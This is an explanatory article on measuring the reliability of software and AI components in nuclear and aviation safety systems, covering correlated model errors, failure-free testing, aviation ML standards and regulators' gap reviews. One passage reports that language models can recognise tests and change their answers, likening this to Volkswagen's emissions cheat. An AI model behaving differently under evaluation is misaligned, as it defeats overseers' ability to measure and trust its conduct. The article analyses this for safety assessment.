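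Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for groups of three, which is about 18 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been around one in a million. Neither experiment showed that diversity is useless, so it deserves some credit, but the amount has to come from measurement because multiplying the individual rates gives far too much.

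### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Writing a program several times used to be expensive, but an AI coding agent can now do it in minutes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the launch-interceptor experiment with AI in place of students. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 attempts, and 48 passed the 200 entry tests. The agents were better programmers than the students, and 27 of the 48 programs made no errors in a million cases. The rest failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, there were 419 such cases, compared with fewer than three expected.

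Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

Voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. Ron and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the technique is useful. Voting does protect against isolated bad programs, and one such program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the original average. But the improvement is about threefold, compared with about eighteenfold for the students. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their programs had the same fault and outvoted the third.

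One specification is limited evidence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems and twelve models, several of which were small or dated. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, this figure fell to 24 per cent. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Programs also failed together more often on inputs at the limits of the permitted range, which is discouraging for safety work because accidents tend to happen there.

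The same pattern appears when models answer questions instead of writing code. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some of that agreement is expected, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. It is more worrying that the most accurate models agreed most in their errors, even when they came from different companies.

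A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90 per cent of the time. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes did not show which one. Combining models also adds little in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging all three models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts.

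These figures do not convert into a β for a power plant, because they come from exam questions and programming contests rather than plant demands. None of them would justify the 5 per cent that engineers might use for well-separated hardware. A second language model that checks the first should therefore get little credit in a reliability calculation until someone has measured how often both miss the same error on the actual task. An AI system installed at several reactors could also fail at all of them from the same cause, as CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out.

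### How many failure-free tests are enough

If nobody can calculate a program's failure rate from its parts, the remaining method is to test the whole. Suppose the true PFD is p. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the PFD is below p, the tester needs enough tests that a program with a PFD of p would pass them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

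(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln(1 − C) / p

For a PFD of 10⁻⁴ and 99 per cent confidence, −ln(0.01) is 4.605, so n is about 46,000. For a function that works continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of demands, and the required time is −ln(1 − C)/λ.

| Claim | Confidence | Testing without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| PFD below 10⁻² | 99% | 459 demands |
| PFD below 10⁻³ | 99% | 4,603 demands |
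| PFD below 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 46,050 demands |
| Rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 95% | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 95% | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

Here, 99 per cent confidence means that if the PFD were exactly 10⁻⁴, only one test campaign in a hundred would get through 46,050 demands without a failure. It does not mean that there is a 99 per cent probability that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴, because that probability would also depend on what the assessor believed before the test.

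The formula holds only if the tester draws demands at random, in the same proportions as in service, and can recognise every wrong result. The program must also stay the same. If it fails once and the owner does not change it, about 66,400 demands with no further failure would support the same claim. If the owner corrects the fault, the program is new and strictly the count starts again, because the correction may have introduced a worse fault.

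A reactor trip system can meet these conditions reasonably well. If a simulator takes one minute to run each demand, 46,050 demands take 32 days. Flight-control software can't be tested this quickly, because it runs continuously and its inputs depend on what it did a moment earlier. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to accumulate three billion hours.

Standards differ on whether to attempt this kind of measurement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, though the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict reliability from development data, on the ground that they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

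### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

Two papers from 1993 examined the possible ways around this problem and found that each ran into it again. In the first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a flight computer with an allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

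One possible way around this is to extrapolate the trend in the failure rate as programmers find and remove faults. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If the line continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections. But by then the faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

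Another is to combine several moderately reliable versions. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million executions and run once a second. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails about once in 100 million hours. If they don't, the failure rate could be as high as about one in a hundred per hour. To find out whether they do, someone has to measure how often two versions fail together, and for the system to meet its target, that rate has to be about as low as the target itself. Butler and Finelli give an example in which the versions fail together a thousand times more often than independence predicts. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

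That left two choices, and they liked neither. One was to settle for a target that tests can confirm, and the other was to stop expecting experiments to confirm the target. The UK's nuclear regulator has in effect chosen the first by setting a limit of 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based system. Aviation has chosen the second and relies on the development process.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by asking what a rational observer should believe. Someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing should put its chance of surviving a further time t at

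t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the odds that it will run another 1,000 without failure are even. For even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also show that testing brings diminishing returns. In one command and control system, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times the average. Returns diminish because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults may hardly ever appear. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

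These arguments limit what anyone can know about a program's reliability. A program may well achieve 10⁻⁹, and airliners' service record suggests that some come close, but this is difficult to show before the aircraft enters service. Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets where engineers quantify every other risk.

### What earlier evidence can add

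Before anyone tests a program, an assessor has evidence about it from reviews, proofs and the supplier's earlier products. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor expresses this evidence as a prior belief, which the test results then strengthen or weaken.

The danger is that the prior, rather than the testing, determines the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an assessor who wants to claim even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by more or less believing it before the test. A supplier's good record helps less than one might expect. If a method has succeeded on all n previous products, an observer with no other information should put the chance that it succeeds on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still about an 8 per cent chance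 that the next product falls short.

Conservative Bayesian inference leaves less room for wishful thinking because the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the most pessimistic result consistent with them. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) covers the case of an expert who makes a claim about a system and can state their confidence in it.

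For example, suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure that a trip program contains no dangerous fault, but has no idea how often it would fail if it did contain one. Before any tests, the assessor can claim a PFD no better than 0.1, because a faulty program might fail on every demand. After 4,600 failure-free demands, a program that bad can be ruled out. The worst remaining possibility is a program that fails about once in 4,400 demands, which is often enough to matter but rarely enough to have passed the tests by luck. Even if the assessor assigns the whole 10 per cent of doubt to that case, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most about 8.5 × 10⁻⁶.

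| Belief before testing | Expected PFD after 4,600 failure-free demands |
|---|---|
| No information (all values equally likely) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% sure of no dangerous fault | At most 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% sure of no dangerous fault | At most 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 90% sure that the PFD is below 10⁻⁴ | At most 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Well-founded confidence in a program's correctness can thus greatly reduce the testing needed, as Rushby's argument about perfect programs also implied. The method provides no way to derive the 90 per cent, and nobody has the data to tie such a figure to a development process. An assessor who wrote 90 per cent when the evidence supported only 50 would report a PFD seven times too low.

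A neural network loses most of this benefit. Developers train it to be right as often as possible and expect it to be wrong sometimes, so an assessor has little reason to believe that it contains no dangerous error. The last row of the table then applies. Its result is no better than the assessor's starting belief of 10⁻⁴, and more tests would lower it only to that level.

### What changes when the software is an AI model

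The formula for failure-free tests applies to anything that gives right and wrong answers, including an AI model. A mediocre model's error rate is easy to measure. If an assistant gets about one question in a hundred wrong, 10,000 questions will establish its error rate to within about a fifth of the true value. The tests are also quick to run, since a model that takes a second per answer can get through 46,050 questions in 13 hours.

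Marking the answers takes much longer. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need more than four years. Developers therefore often use a second model as the judge, which brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A plant that tests one model with another would tend to miss the mistakes that both make.

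#### Unfamiliar inputs and unknown use

Developers usually set aside part of a data collection for testing and train the model on the rest, so the test measures performance on familiar cases. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the collection, and the model fails on every demand of that kind. Its PFD is then at least 10⁻³, but the model could still pass 46,050 tests drawn from the collection, which would appear to support a claim of 10⁻⁴. Doubling the number of tests would not help, because none would be of the missing kind.

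Conventional software can also receive inputs that nobody thought of, but a programmer who writes "trip above this pressure" knows what the program will do at every higher pressure, including those that have never occurred. A learned component has no such rule, and its output for an unfamiliar combination of readings may be arbitrary.

Physics and the plant's safety analysis give some idea of which demands a trip system will face. There is no comparable list for a document assistant, because its demands are whatever engineers decide to type. They will probably ask harder questions once the easy ones have gone well. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment, and that there is no known method for converting it to another environment. A supplier's error rate from one set of plants is therefore weak evidence of how the product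 will perform at a plant that uses it differently.

#### Models that recognise a test

Statistical testing also assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in service. Engineers have rarely had to question this. The best-known exception is Volkswagen's diesel software, which the company's engineers wrote to detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test and to clean the exhaust properly only then.

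Large language models can learn to detect tests without anyone programming them to. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute warns more generally, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that its pre-release tests indicate a weakening of several properties that let people monitor AI systems.

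A model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. If it does, no number of such tests will establish its failure rate in service, and the tester cannot assume that the difference is small. The best remedy is to make test and service conditions identical, for instance by feeding the model live plant data for months and recording its answers without acting on them. This works for routine operation, but very few emergencies will occur during the trial.

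The problem mainly concerns general-purpose language models, which learn from text that includes a great deal about AI testing. It hardly applies to a small network that turns pump vibration into a health score, because such a network has no information about tests and nothing in its training would make it behave differently during them.

### "No method exists"

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They concluded that such a component is therefore difficult to trust with a function at any level of integrity, and that the equipment around it may have to provide the integrity instead. Anyone can still propose a number, but these three regulators would probably doubt it.

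Taken literally, the statement is too strong. Suppose a supplier freezes a neural network that recognises coolant leaks from sensor readings. Engineers simulate 46,050 leaks, with sizes and locations in the proportions that the plant's risk assessment predicts, and the network detects them all. By the formula, its PFD on leaks of that kind is below 10⁻⁴ with 99 per cent confidence, just as it would be for a conventional program. The engineers at Darlington used random plant conditions in much the same way.

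The regulators also argue that AI systems have so many internal states that testing alone cannot give significant assurance. This is a good reason to doubt that tests will find every error, but not to reject a statistical estimate, because the formula does not depend on how many internal states the system has. An opinion poll can likewise be accurate without reaching most voters, as long as the sample is fair.

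The regulators' statement is easier to defend if it means that no method gives a number they could rely on for all the conditions a safety function may face. The claim about coolant leaks depends on the simulator and on the assumed mix of leaks. Reviewers of a conventional program can reduce some of the remaining doubt by reading the code and checking how it behaves outside the tested cases, but they can check much less in a neural network. The paper adds that a system that keeps learning in service can quickly make earlier results obsolete, although an owner can avoid this by freezing the model.

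To try to narrow the gap, a group at the University of Liverpool divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, the group estimates how often real inputs will fall in it and how often the network errs on them, then multiplies the two. Adding up the results gives an estimate of the overall error rate. This method makes the assumptions explicit and shows where more testing would help. It works best with few input variables, because each added sensor multiplies the number of cells.

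In 2025, a team at Anthropic proposed a different method for language models. The researchers estimate how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer rather than counting failures, and they include probabilities far too small to show up in ordinary testing. They then use the statistics of extreme values, which engineers apply to floods, to predict the worst case among many more questions. In their experiments, the predictions held for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested.

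A factor of a thousand would be a large gain if a regulator accepted it, since it could in principle turn a few thousand tests into evidence about millions of uses. But both methods need a sample of the inputs that the model will meet in service, and their estimates can be wrong if those inputs change. For a serious accident at a nuclear plant, operators have almost no real data to sample from.

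## Adapting the standards to software that learns from data

Aviation has gone further than nuclear power in rewriting its software standards for learned components. In 2019 SAE International, which publishes standards for vehicles and aircraft, and EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, formed a joint committee on AI. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns about gaps in the existing standards. It has since been drafting a standard to fill them, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is writing similar rules. Both the draft standard and EASA's draft rules keep the conventional process for the rest of the aircraft and add a new one for the learned components.

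### Where the chain from requirement to test breaks

Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in a camera image and tell the pilots how far they are from its centre line. The company can write a high-level requirement, such as an error of less than 3 metres in 99 per cent of images, but not the low-level requirements beneath it, because nobody knows how to state in rules which patterns of pixels make up a runway. Instead, it collects thousands of images labelled with the right answer, and a training program adjusts the network's weights until the network's answers match the labels. The labelled images replace the low-level requirements. If they include no snow-covered runways, the requirements have a gap that a reviewer will not find by reading documents.

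Traceability fails next, because each weight contributes a little to many different answers. No weight belongs to a single requirement, as the line of the turbine program that applied the 2-bar limit did. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, lists this among the main gaps, along with the difficulty of understanding the design at all. Tracing backwards from the weights to the requirements, which would expose something like the turbine program's leftover workshop switch, does not work either. A network might have learnt to recognise a runway by the hills around the airport, and nobody would see that in the weights.

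Structural coverage is not a meaningful measure of testing for a neural network, because the network's code is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds numbers, and processing one image runs all of it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that "100% coverage can be obtained with a single test case". Researchers have tried instead to count how many of the network's internal units a set of tests switches on, but this is a poor substitute. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise this count exposed fewer defects.

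The limits of valid use are also unclear. If the camera points at a motorway, the network may still output a distance from the centre line, as it would over a runway, because nothing in its weights marks the limits of its training data.

These losses matter more at the stricter design assurance levels. The runway company could meet most of DO-178C's objectives at Level D, which does not require code review or coverage measurement. Levels C to A add checks that a network cannot satisfy, so a replacement procedure has to supply more of the evidence as the level rises.

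### Defining the domain and specifying the data

Engineers draw the conventional process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. ED-324 and EASA's guidance add a second V for the learning process, which makes a W. EASA calls the evidence from this added work "learning assurance." It should show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements on new inputs as well as familiar ones.

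The applicant first identifies the part of the system that learns. ED-324 calls this the machine learning constituent, which includes the model and the data processing around it. For the runway finder, that processing includes the code that crops and rescales each camera image, since a scaling error would make the output wrong just as a bad weight would.

The company next defines the operational design domain, which might list the runway's surface and width, the approach angle, the distance, the time of day, visibility, rain and the camera's position. If each of these eight conditions has four ranges, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, too many to fly an approach in each. The company could still collect images covering every pair of ranges from different conditions, since there are only 448 pairs. This could miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine, such as a low sun on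 wet concrete.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's framework offers developers only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into a domain for the learned component, and on tracing that domain to the network. For example, developers have to turn the assumption that "the crew will have the runway in sight" into a range of visibilities and then into a set of images.

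The applicant then writes requirements for how complete, accurate and representative the data must be and how correct its labels must be, and checks the data against them. Errors in the labels limit the accuracy that a test can show. For example, if one label in 100 is wrong, the applicant cannot use those labels to show that the network is right 999 times in 1,000.

Developers divide the data into three sets. They train on the first, use the second to compare versions of the model, and keep the third for the final test. EASA wants the sets to be independent, which requires care with video because a camera that takes 30 images a second produces long runs of nearly identical pictures. If developers assign these to the sets at random, almost every test image will be nearly identical to one in the training set, and the network will score well on runways that were in its training data. Dividing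 the data by airport gives a lower score that better reflects how the network will perform at new airports.

### Training and testing on new data

Developers train the model on powerful computers on the ground. They record the data, settings and software that produced each version, so that an auditor can trace a fault in the delivered model back to its source. EASA prefers developers to rely little on the training tools and concentrate on checking the finished model. A developer who wants credit for the training process must qualify the tools, much as DO-178C requires for a compiler whose output nobody checks.

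The finished network has to generalise, meaning perform about as well on new inputs from its domain as it did in training. EASA's guidance asks for a bound on the difference, expressed as a number. The mathematics of learning can supply one, but how useful it is depends on which data the developer relies on. Suppose the company wants 99 per cent confidence that the true error rate is no more than one percentage point above the measured one. For a finished network and n fresh test images, a result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

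n = ln(1/0.01) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 23,000

If the company relies on the training images instead, it has to allow for the fact that training chose the weights to fit those images. The guarantee must then hold for every network that training could have chosen. Even a tiny network with 13,300 weights of 32 bits each has 2⁴²⁵⁶⁰⁰ possible settings, and the logarithm of that number joins the formula:

n = [425,600 × ln 2 + ln(1/0.01)] / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 1.5 billion

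More refined bounds need fewer images, but for large networks they are usually still much weaker than a test on fresh data, so in practice most of the evidence comes from the third data set. Both methods, like the formula for failure-free tests, assume that the test conditions match those in service. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to look for practical ways of meeting EASA's objectives. The project covered generalisation, the completeness of data and robustness (EASA, 2026).

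A network is robust if small or unusual changes to its input do not disrupt its output. Testers might darken an image slightly, blur it, add a raindrop to the lens or shift the camera by a degree, and measure how much the output changes.

An average does not show where errors fall, so the committee's presentation is too simple in describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A runway finder that is right in 99 per cent of images could be wrong once in every hundred images, which a filter could smooth over, or it could be wrong in every image at one airport. Only the second case endangers a landing, and a developer has to break the results down by condition to tell the two apart.

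### Checking the network again on the aircraft's computer

The aircraft's computer is smaller than the one used for training, so engineers often convert the weights to a more compact form, which can change the network's answers. For example, the values 0.510 and 0.506 both become 0.508 when stored as 8-bit numbers in steps of 1/128. If these were the network's scores for two possible answers, the answers would be tied after conversion.

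The applicant must therefore document every conversion and show that it has not made the model worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to compare the trained model with the version running in the complete system, because examining the software and hardware items one at a time cannot show this. DO-178C and DO-254 still apply unchanged to the underlying code and chips. If the owner later moves the model to a different processor, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and an impact analysis is needed to establish which steps to repeat.

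FAA staff think ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the deployed model, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. Critics have long said the same of the FAA and DO-178C. The agency expects applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data covers the valid inputs. The FAA's position is stronger because the industry has no service record linking a careful learning process to a safe model, as it has for conventional software development.

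### Proving what a network will never do

Researchers have extended formal methods from conventional programs to neural networks, using proof tools called verifiers. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this among the kinds of evidence EASA might come to accept. Most of the research has used the same example, ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones.

The designers of ACAS Xu calculated the best manoeuvre for a huge number of encounters and stored the results in a table of about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. In 2016 researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, one for each combination of the previous instruction and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height. Together the networks take up about 3 megabytes. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,300 weights. It takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed,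 and scores five instructions: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

A neuron of this kind adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If a verifier knew which neurons were passing on a sum, the network would reduce to a simple linear formula. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the verifier has to deal with most of them in bulk. A network with two neurons shows how:

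output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. If it considers the neurons separately, the first can be as high as 2 and the second as low as 0, so the output could be 2 and the proof fails. The verifier then splits the problem at x = 1. Below that point, the second neuron is off and the output is x, which is at most 1. Above it, the output is x − (x − 1), which is always 1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so the proof succeeds.

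In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied this idea to ACAS Xu with a tool called Reluplex. They proved that 42 of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds. They also found a fault in one network. When the aircraft were far apart in height and the last instruction had been a weak left turn, the network should have continued that turn or declared the conflict over, but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

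Proofs about a network's individual instructions do not show that the aircraft will avoid each other. In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed whole encounters, in which the drone turns, the geometry changes and a network gives a new instruction. Even under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors and an intruder that flies in a straight line, they found encounters that ended in a collision.

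By 2023 the leading tools in the field's annual competition could prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties were much weaker. They typically state that the classifier's answer for one particular picture will stay the same if its pixels change very slightly, so each picture needs its own proof.

ACAS Xu is also unusually easy to specify. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers and check the network's output against the correct answers in the original table. The runway company has no such table, and it cannot define "every image of a runway" in terms of pixels, so it has no complete statement to prove. A network that reads a dozen plant sensors is closer to ACAS Xu, and formal verification could contribute more there than it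 can for camera-based networks or language models.

Even a sound proof may not hold for the installed software, because most verifiers treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard at MIT used rounding errors to construct inputs that fooled neural networks which had been verified as robust.

### What the two aviation drafts leave out

Neither aviation document is final. The joint committee planned to publish ED-324 in June 2026, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

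EASA published its first proposal for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. It contains general specifications, which a second proposal is to connect to the rules for particular parts of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic control. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published the second proposal. In the meantime, EASA sets special conditions for individual applicants, based on its earlier guidance.

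| | ED-324, first edition | NPA 2025-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of learning | Supervised learning only (from labelled examples) | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| Learning in service | Excluded | Excluded for safety-related systems |
| Criticality | Up to DAL C | An initial limit |
| Role of the AI | Set by the hazard assessment | Assisting people or working with them |
| Left for later | Reinforcement learning, security, human factors | Reinforcement learning, rule-based, hybrid and generative AI |

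The NPA column draws on Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* and on EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Neither NPA 2025-07 nor ED-324 covers large language models. The NPA explicitly excludes generative AI. ED-324 excludes these models because of how developers train them, largely on unlabelled text and then often with reinforcement learning. An airline that wants to use a language model for safety-related tasks in the cockpit therefore has no agreed procedure to follow.

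The ban on learning in service is a minor restriction by comparison, because developers can still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version as a controlled change.

The limit on criticality has the greatest effect. Under the aviation scale, it rules out any function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Demonstrating Level C's usual target of 10⁻⁵ failures per flight hour takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, while Level B's 10⁻⁷ would take 30 million, so the limit falls close to the point where testing stops being practical. A developer can't avoid the limit by arguing that the network is only a small part of a larger system, because EASA doesn't lower the level for that reason.

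This protection depends on an accurate hazard assessment. Boeing rated the MCAS hazard as "major", which would have been within the limit. That rating was based on a mistaken assumption about how pilots would react, so ED-324's omission of human factors is more serious than it looks. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on human factors.

EASA is already exploring some of the excluded areas. In June 2026 it released a draft of its latest concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built from explicit rules and logic) and operations where there may be no person present (EASA, 2026). The paper is technical guidance and does not change any rules.

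Pilots and EASA disagree about how well people must understand a model. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, told Halldale that systems whose decisions nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. EASA asks for explanations suited to each reader, with technical detail for engineers and enough for a pilot to judge a recommendation. Where nobody can fully understand the model, it expects other safety measures to compensate. The association's position, applied strictly, would exclude most neural networks, including a runway finder that had passed every test. EASA's position is more practical but relies heavily on those other measures.

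### Functional safety standards

Outside aviation, many industries start from IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010. It mentions AI only in passing, as a technique for correcting faults, and does not recommend it for SIL 2 or above. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies a use of AI in two ways. The first is the role the AI plays:

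| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of a safety function | A network that can command a reactor trip |
| B | A tool for developing a safety system | An assistant that writes or checks trip software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Maintenance advice that makes a turbine trip more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and adequately separated from it | Electricity price forecasts on an office network |

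Levels A and B each have two subdivisions, depending on whether the AI can make decisions automatically. The feedwater pump adviser would be at level C, because an engineer who follows its advice to postpone tests makes the pump less reliable.

The second classification is based on how well existing methods fit the technology. Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give enough assurance. For Class III, nobody has identified such methods. A small network with a few bounded inputs might reach Class II, while a general-purpose language model in a safety function would be hard to place anywhere but Class III.

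TR 5469 is useful for sorting applications, but it is informative only, so nobody can certify a product to it. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. A company that meets such requirements would still have to show separately that its product achieves the failure rate for its SIL.

### What the NRC found in its own guides

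The NRC has taken a different route from the aviation bodies and looked for the places where its existing rulebook does not fit AI. Its 2024 review of more than 500 regulatory guides, with the Southwest Research Institute, found 71 with potential gaps, about one in seven. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, lists eight categories:

- actions that a guide implies a person will perform by hand
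- special computations
- tests before and during start-up that may omit AI
- living conditions for staff where a plant runs autonomously
- periodic testing, monitoring and reporting
- software for critical applications
- support for radiation safety
- other matters, including training and human factors

Several of these have little to do with neural networks themselves. A guide on keeping a control room habitable, for example, assumes that people work there. The software category is the hardest to adapt, because its guides rely on the methods that don't work for learned components.

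The institute recommended new guidance on data quality, systematic testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design, and the testing of computations and predictions. It also suggested running a pilot programme and looking at other agencies' work. An NRC working group then compared nine ways to proceed and preferred five, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a single regulatory guide on AI for all applications. The four least preferred were revising the guides one by one, relying on consensus standards for AI, changing nothing, and starting a new rulemaking.

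The low ranking of consensus standards is notable because the NRC's normal policy is to endorse them where it can. The review had found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily address the gaps. Adelard's route map likewise treats AI standards as immature. ED-324 might eventually help, but it was written for aircraft and air traffic systems, and the first edition does not cover anything close to a reactor trip.

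The working group also qualified the finding that the NRC's framework is generally sufficient by ranking "change nothing" among its least preferred options. The US National Academies were more pessimistic in 2025. Their report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* describes a gap between machine learning methods, which aim for good average performance, and safety engineering methods, which concentrate on rare and severe failures. It calls for research into new ways of testing and evaluating safety-critical systems that use machine learning.

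The two conclusions are compatible because they answer different questions. The NRC asked whether its regulations cover AI. They do, because a requirement that a safety system must work applies whatever technology the system uses. The National Academies asked whether engineers have the methods to show that a learned component works. The second question matters more to an applicant, and the NRC cannot settle it by writing guidance. To write a guide on testing for rare events, the NRC would have to specify how many tests are enough for an accident that has never happened, and there is no accepted answer.

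Waiting also has a drawback, since the working group acknowledged that, without guidance, both applicants and reviewers find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. It recommended starting with specific uses, such as the online monitoring of equipment, and applying the lessons to other areas. This order is sensible because monitoring produces plenty of ordinary data to test against, and an engineer can often check the result by opening the machine.

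## Building and reviewing the safety argument in two trial cases

No standard specifies how much evidence is enough for a learned component, so an applicant has to argue in a safety case that its evidence is sufficient. Two recent US trials developed parts of such a case for AI software. In one, engineers at GE wrote arguments for a neural network that helps steer an aircraft along the runway. In the other, one national laboratory wrote a mock application for software that diagnoses faults, and a second laboratory reviewed it for the NRC.

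### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. The argument is the reasoning that connects them. For a pressure transmitter inside a reactor's containment, the top claim might be that it will stay accurate during a pipe break at any time in its 40-year life. Three smaller claims could support this:

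- The test sample was as worn as a 40-year-old transmitter.
- The steam test was at least as severe as the accident.
- The installed transmitters are the same as the sample.

A reviewer can challenge the evidence, the reasoning or the wording. The evidence is flawed if the laboratory assumed the wrong activation energy, because its oven records then do not support the first claim. The reasoning has a gap because all three claims could be true and the transmitter could still fail if an earthquake cracked a seal before the steam arrived, so the case needs a fourth claim about earthquakes. The wording is vague because "accurate" means little until someone states the largest acceptable error.

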